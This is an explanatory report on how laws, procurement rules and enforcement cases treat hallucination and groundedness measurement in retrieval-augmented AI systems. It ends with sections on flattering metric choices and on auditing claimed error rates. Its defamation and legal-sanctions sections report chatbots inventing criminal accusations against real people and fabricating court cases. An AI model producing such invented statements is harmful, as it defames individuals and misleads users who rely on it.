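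The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must also state the accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Act sets no minimum score, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* says the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy.

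The provider of a RAG system could therefore probably declare groundedness, factual correctness or both. The choice matters because the two scores can differ widely, as they did in the Khmer study.

The duty covers uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products, but not the headphone shop's assistant.

It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Systems already on the market when the duty starts are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring assistant for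 private employers that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and UK data protection law has the same principle. This duty concerns truth rather than groundedness, so if the shop's assistant reads an outdated order record and tells a customer that they still owe money, the answer is grounded but may breach the principle. The principle doesn't cover errors about the shop's return policy, which isn't personal data.

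*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes several attempts by regulators to apply the principle to language models. The UK's data protection authority consulted on how the principle applies to a model's output. The Swedish authority lists RAG, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to reduce false output. A report for the European Data Protection Board separates an agent's accuracy on the whole task from its accuracy at each step, much as the step-level checks in the previous section do.

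Guidance like the Swedish list risks letting a company install RAG, record it as an accuracy measure and never test the answers. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested all used retrieval and still made frequent errors.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have false data about them corrected. Li and colleagues argue that this right works badly for language models, because it depends on someone finding and fixing the error, and a model may make a false statement in one conversation but not in the next. A RAG system is easier to correct, since its operator can edit the record it retrieves. But the model may still repeat what it learned in training, so the operator would need a replacement test to show that answers follow the new record. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

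### Standards and purchasing in the United States

In 2024, NIST published its generative AI profile, a voluntary companion to its risk management framework. The profile lists invented content, which it calls "confabulation," as one of 12 risks. It suggests that organizations verify the sources and citations in a system's output before release and while the system is running, which is close to a citation audit.

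Federal purchasing rules have more force, because a vendor that wants the contract has to meet its terms. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to write the principles of ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking" into their contracts for language models. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

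The part about uncertainty matches the test cases with missing or conflicting passages described earlier. An assistant that guesses when its documents don't settle the question would violate the principle even if the guess were right.

The memo sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always request four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report bad output. A model card often includes benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't specify which ones. If an agency wants more, it can ask about:

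- what the developer did in training that affects the "factuality and grounding" of outputs
- instructions that tell the model how to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory
- benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions
- features that make the model cite its sources.

Only this optional level mentions grounding, and the agency learns what the developer did but not how often the system makes unsupported claims. The memo suggests asking for both the results and the test method for political bias, but mentions only scores for accuracy.

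Vendors may therefore put more work into measuring political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* presented the memo as an order to measure political bias and barely mentioned accuracy. According to the memo, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for some products, such as a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The memo bars no particular model, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out, and it exempts national security systems. Agencies have begun to apply it, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on how to do so.

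The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts for much of the government, has proposed tougher terms. Its March 2026 draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model follows the two principles. The June draft deletes those words, so contractors would have to ensure that the model follows them (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

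No contractor can ensure that every answer is true. If a RAG system accurately reports an agency's outdated manual, the draft might hold the contractor responsible. Three other terms would affect testing:

- The system must keep a record, open to audit, of how it got from input to output, including its use of retrieval. An evaluator needs much the same record to check groundedness.
- The contractor must report any change that may materially reduce truthfulness within seven days of identifying it. To notice such a change, the contractor would have to rerun its tests after each update.
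- The government may test the system without warning, using benchmarks that it keeps secret unless it takes action against the contractor for bias.

GSA accepted comments until August 3, 2026, and the clause binds nobody until GSA issues a final version.

### An advertised rate of less than 0.001%

The best-known enforcement case about a hallucination rate is Texas's case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment plans. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 per 100,000. Four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data. The state's attorney general alleged that the advertised rate was false or misleading and announced a settlement in September 2024 (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024).

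Under its settlement with the Texas Attorney General, whenever Pieces advertises a metric about its AI's output in the next five years, it must define the metric and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses of its products. Pieces paid no penalty, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024).

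The settlement doesn't establish that the rate was wrong. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated the rate accurately. It added that the attorney general can end the agreement after one year on request.

The advertised "1 per 100,000" could refer to summaries, claims or words, and someone has to decide which errors are severe. To support that figure, people would also have to check about 300,000 items without finding a single severe error, by the 3/n rule from the previous section.

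### Liability for a wrong answer

In 2022, a man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after flying, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Air Canada refused to pay, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and found that a customer doesn't have to check one part of a website against another.

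A groundedness judge given the linked page would have failed that answer. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is a warning to any company that relies on a link to excuse a wrong summary. The headphone shop also has reason to keep its help pages current, because a customer harmed by an outdated page could make the same complaint about a fully grounded answer.

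Defamation cases give developers a weaker reason to test. Li and colleagues recount that ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man he had murdered his children, and falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment, citing a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him while summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes.

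If a warning is enough to defeat a claim, a developer may find it cheaper to add warnings than to run tests. Li and colleagues say such disclaimers function "more as liability shields than as substantive tools of user empowerment". Other courts may not follow the Georgia ruling, and a company's own help assistant differs from a general chatbot because customers reasonably expect a company to know its own policies.

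Courts have also penalized lawyers for citing cases that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief with fictitious cases from ChatGPT, and many similar rulings have followed. These penalties give lawyers a reason to ask vendors about citations. The most obvious question is whether the cited cases exist, which software can easily check against a database. A vendor that checks only this will miss real cases that don't support the text.

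### Rules about harmful content

The strictest new European rule concerns imagery. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider can hardly demonstrate that without testing. The lawmakers also allowed for legitimate attempts to produce abuse material as part of an evaluation, where national law permits them. The ban applies to a specific output, while the accuracy duty leaves the provider to choose a metric. The ban also took effect a year before the first part of that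 duty. These differences alone would lead a developer with limited time to test for harmful content first. The rule matters little for a text-only document assistant, because it covers images, video, audio and similar material.

The EU's Digital Services Act creates another reason to measure harmful content. Platforms that moderate content with automated tools must report at least once a year on the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms must also assess risks to fundamental rights. The reported error rate applies to the moderation tool and does not measure whether an AI answer is supported by its sources.

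The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms and search services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and content harmful to children. Its regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 that AI tools that search several websites or databases can count as search services. A public RAG assistant that searches the web may therefore have to assess whether its answers expose children to material about self-harm, but the Act doesn't require it to check whether those answers match the pages it found.

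In August 2025, 44 US state attorneys general sent a letter warning leading AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children, after reports that chatbots had engaged children in sexualized conversations. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general sent a letter asking developers to test models for sycophantic and delusional output before release. The letters create no new duties, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, as the Pieces case shows.

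Industry benchmarks have similar priorities. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate, child sexual exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. Two others, defamation and specialized advice, can involve false statements, but no category tests whether the documents a model received support its answer.

### The frontier-model laws

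Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

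These laws don't really address groundedness. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. A legal research tool that misreports cases every day falls far below that threshold. California also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban doesn't cover an inflated accuracy score. The Illinois audits might eventually give outside reviewers more experience with developers' test methods, though the audits cover safety, not document search.

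### The case against relying on accuracy

Li and colleagues think that regulators already pay too much attention to accuracy. They use "hallucination" far more broadly than the definition used here, including flattery, oversimplification and a false appearance of consensus. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make a model more accurate can leave some harms untouched and make others worse. Their argument has three main steps:

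1. **Accuracy isn't truth.** A benchmark measures agreement with a reference answer. A model can combine accurate fragments into a misleading whole.
2. **People check accurate systems less.** As a model improves, users begin to trust individual answers without checking them, so the remaining errors do more damage.
3. **Statements can manipulate without being false.** A chatbot that recommends a sponsored product may give the correct price and a working link. An accuracy test will pass it.

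They also worry that if regulators punish inaccuracy, developers may train models to give safe, mainstream answers, and minority views may become harder to find.

The second step is plausible, but the outcome depends on numbers the paper doesn't provide. Suppose users check 80% of a system's answers and catch every error in those they check. If 10% of answers are wrong, 2% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. Now suppose the error rate falls to 5% and users check only 20% of answers. The share of unnoticed errors rises to 4%, so the more accurate system does more harm. If the error rate instead falls to 2%, with users still checking 20%, the share drops to 1.6% and the more accurate system does less harm. To find out which case applies, researchers would have to measure how much users check as well as how often the system is wrong.

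The third step applies directly to groundedness. An assistant that mentions the full refund but omits the cost of return shipping can still get a perfect groundedness score, so a regulator would also need a completeness score.

They criticize the AI Act partly because they think its accuracy duty is too narrow. The duty covers only high-risk uses, and the code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't list hallucination among systemic risks. This criticism is fair, but one of their examples is doubtful. They say the Act leaves CV evaluation unclassified, but it lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

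In practice, a measurable duty is better than none. A regulator can ask a company for a number, find out how the company got it, and act if the number is misleading. Texas could challenge Pieces because Pieces had published a specific rate. A vague promise of trustworthy AI would have been much harder to challenge. A duty to respect what Li and colleagues call "epistemic integrity" would also leave companies guessing about what to measure.

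Li and colleagues would keep accuracy as a requirement, calling it "necessary, but insufficient". Several of their remedies can also be measured, such as having a model express uncertainty, abstain when it doesn't know, and show its sources, so for RAG systems the two positions are closer than they first appear. A regulator could require a groundedness score together with rates for completeness, wrong answers to unanswerable questions, and warnings about conflicting sources. Li and colleagues' objection is much stronger against a law that accepts one score as proof that a system is trustworthy. It is hard to see which test would detect a gradual loss of diversity in public opinion, so some of their concerns would need a different kind of rule.

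### What the rules have changed so far

There is good evidence that law and public purchasing have created new obligations, but much less that they have led to new tests. US agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 2026, and Pieces accepted disclosure duties. One participant interviewed by Reuel and colleagues named regulation among the few reasons that evaluations get done. None of this shows that a particular rule led a company to measure groundedness when it otherwise would not have.

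Public disclosure hasn't clearly improved either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, even as governments passed new laws. Some of the drop came from changing the indicators and adding less open companies such as xAI, but scores also fell for most companies assessed in both years.

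Developers usually published evaluations of their flagship models but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they revealed more about things like usage policies. They may already have been more open before they signed.

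Business customers may have more influence than lawmakers. The three most transparent companies, including IBM with 95 points, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues didn't test why, but one possible reason is that a business customer, such as a bank buying a document assistant, can refuse to sign until it sees the test results.

Other effects are plausible but undocumented. Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to test more, or to avoid creating records that a court could later demand. Advertising cases may make vendors more careful with the numbers they publish, or lead them to stop publishing any.

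### How a rule can reward a flattering number

A company that can choose its own metric can report a better rate without improving the product. Suppose a vendor of clinical summaries has people check 1,000 summaries, each with 20 claims and 300 words. They find 120 unsupported claims, spread over 100 summaries. The patients' records contradict 60 of these claims, and 4 are severe.

| What the vendor counts | Calculation | Advertised rate |
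|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an unsupported claim | 100/1,000 | 10% |
| Unsupported claims | 120/20,000 | 0.6% |
| Contradicted claims only | 60/20,000 | 0.3% |
| Severe errors per claim | 4/20,000 | 0.02% |
| Severe errors per word | 4/300,000 | 0.0013% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise any of these rates, and its marketing department would prefer the 0.0013%, but a doctor reading one summary needs to know the 10%.

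The AI Act's accuracy duty doesn't clearly prevent this. A provider has to declare its metric, but the Act itself doesn't specify the unit. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, and standards could eventually settle the question. The Texas settlement does better because it requires Pieces to explain what a rate means, so a careful hospital would notice if the rate was per word. But that duty applies only when Pieces advertises a metric, so it could encourage the company not to publish one.

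A purchaser can avoid the problem by choosing the metric itself. GSA's secret benchmarks would make it hard for vendors to select a favorable unit or train a model on the test. They would also make it hard for vendors to point out mistakes in the benchmark, and automated judges make many. It would be fairer to publish the scoring rule and the judge's error rates in advance and keep only the questions secret. The rule should require a rate per answer as well as a rate per claim, and count refusals separately.

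### Checking a claimed hallucination rate

An outsider needs most of the items below to understand what a rate means, and the last one to check whether it is correct.

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The rule for support, including how it treats common knowledge and claims that the sources don't address | See which errors the rate leaves out |
| The unit, the denominator and the number of refusals | Compare the rate with others and convert it to a rate per answer |
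| The number of questions and how the developer chose them | Calculate the margin of error and judge whether the test resembles ordinary use |
| The versions and dates of the model, instructions, retriever and documents | Tell whether the rate describes the product now on sale |
| The judge, with its sensitivity and specificity on human-labeled claims | Correct the rate for the judge's errors |
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | Look for conflicts of interest |
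| A random sample of questions, retrieved passages, answers and verdicts | Relabel the sample and compare the results |

The sample has to be random, and someone other than the developer should draw it. If it contains medical records or private contracts, the developer can't publish it, but an auditor can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The Texas settlement already allows for an independent auditor. The auditor needs the retrieved passages as well as the answers. Xu and colleagues' 11% figure for Google's AI Overviews, for example, is based only on the public pages that the overviews cited.

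An auditor can often test a vendor's reported error rate with a few hundred answers. Suppose a vendor reports that 1% of its system's answers contain an unsupported claim, and an auditor relabels 300 random answers and finds 9 that do. The auditor's estimate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%, so the vendor's figure is probably too low.

Claims of very low error rates are much easier to disprove than to confirm. If a vendor truthfully claims fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding one in a random sample of 300 is below 0.3%, so finding one would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding none would show only that the rate is probably below 1%, a thousand times the advertised figure.
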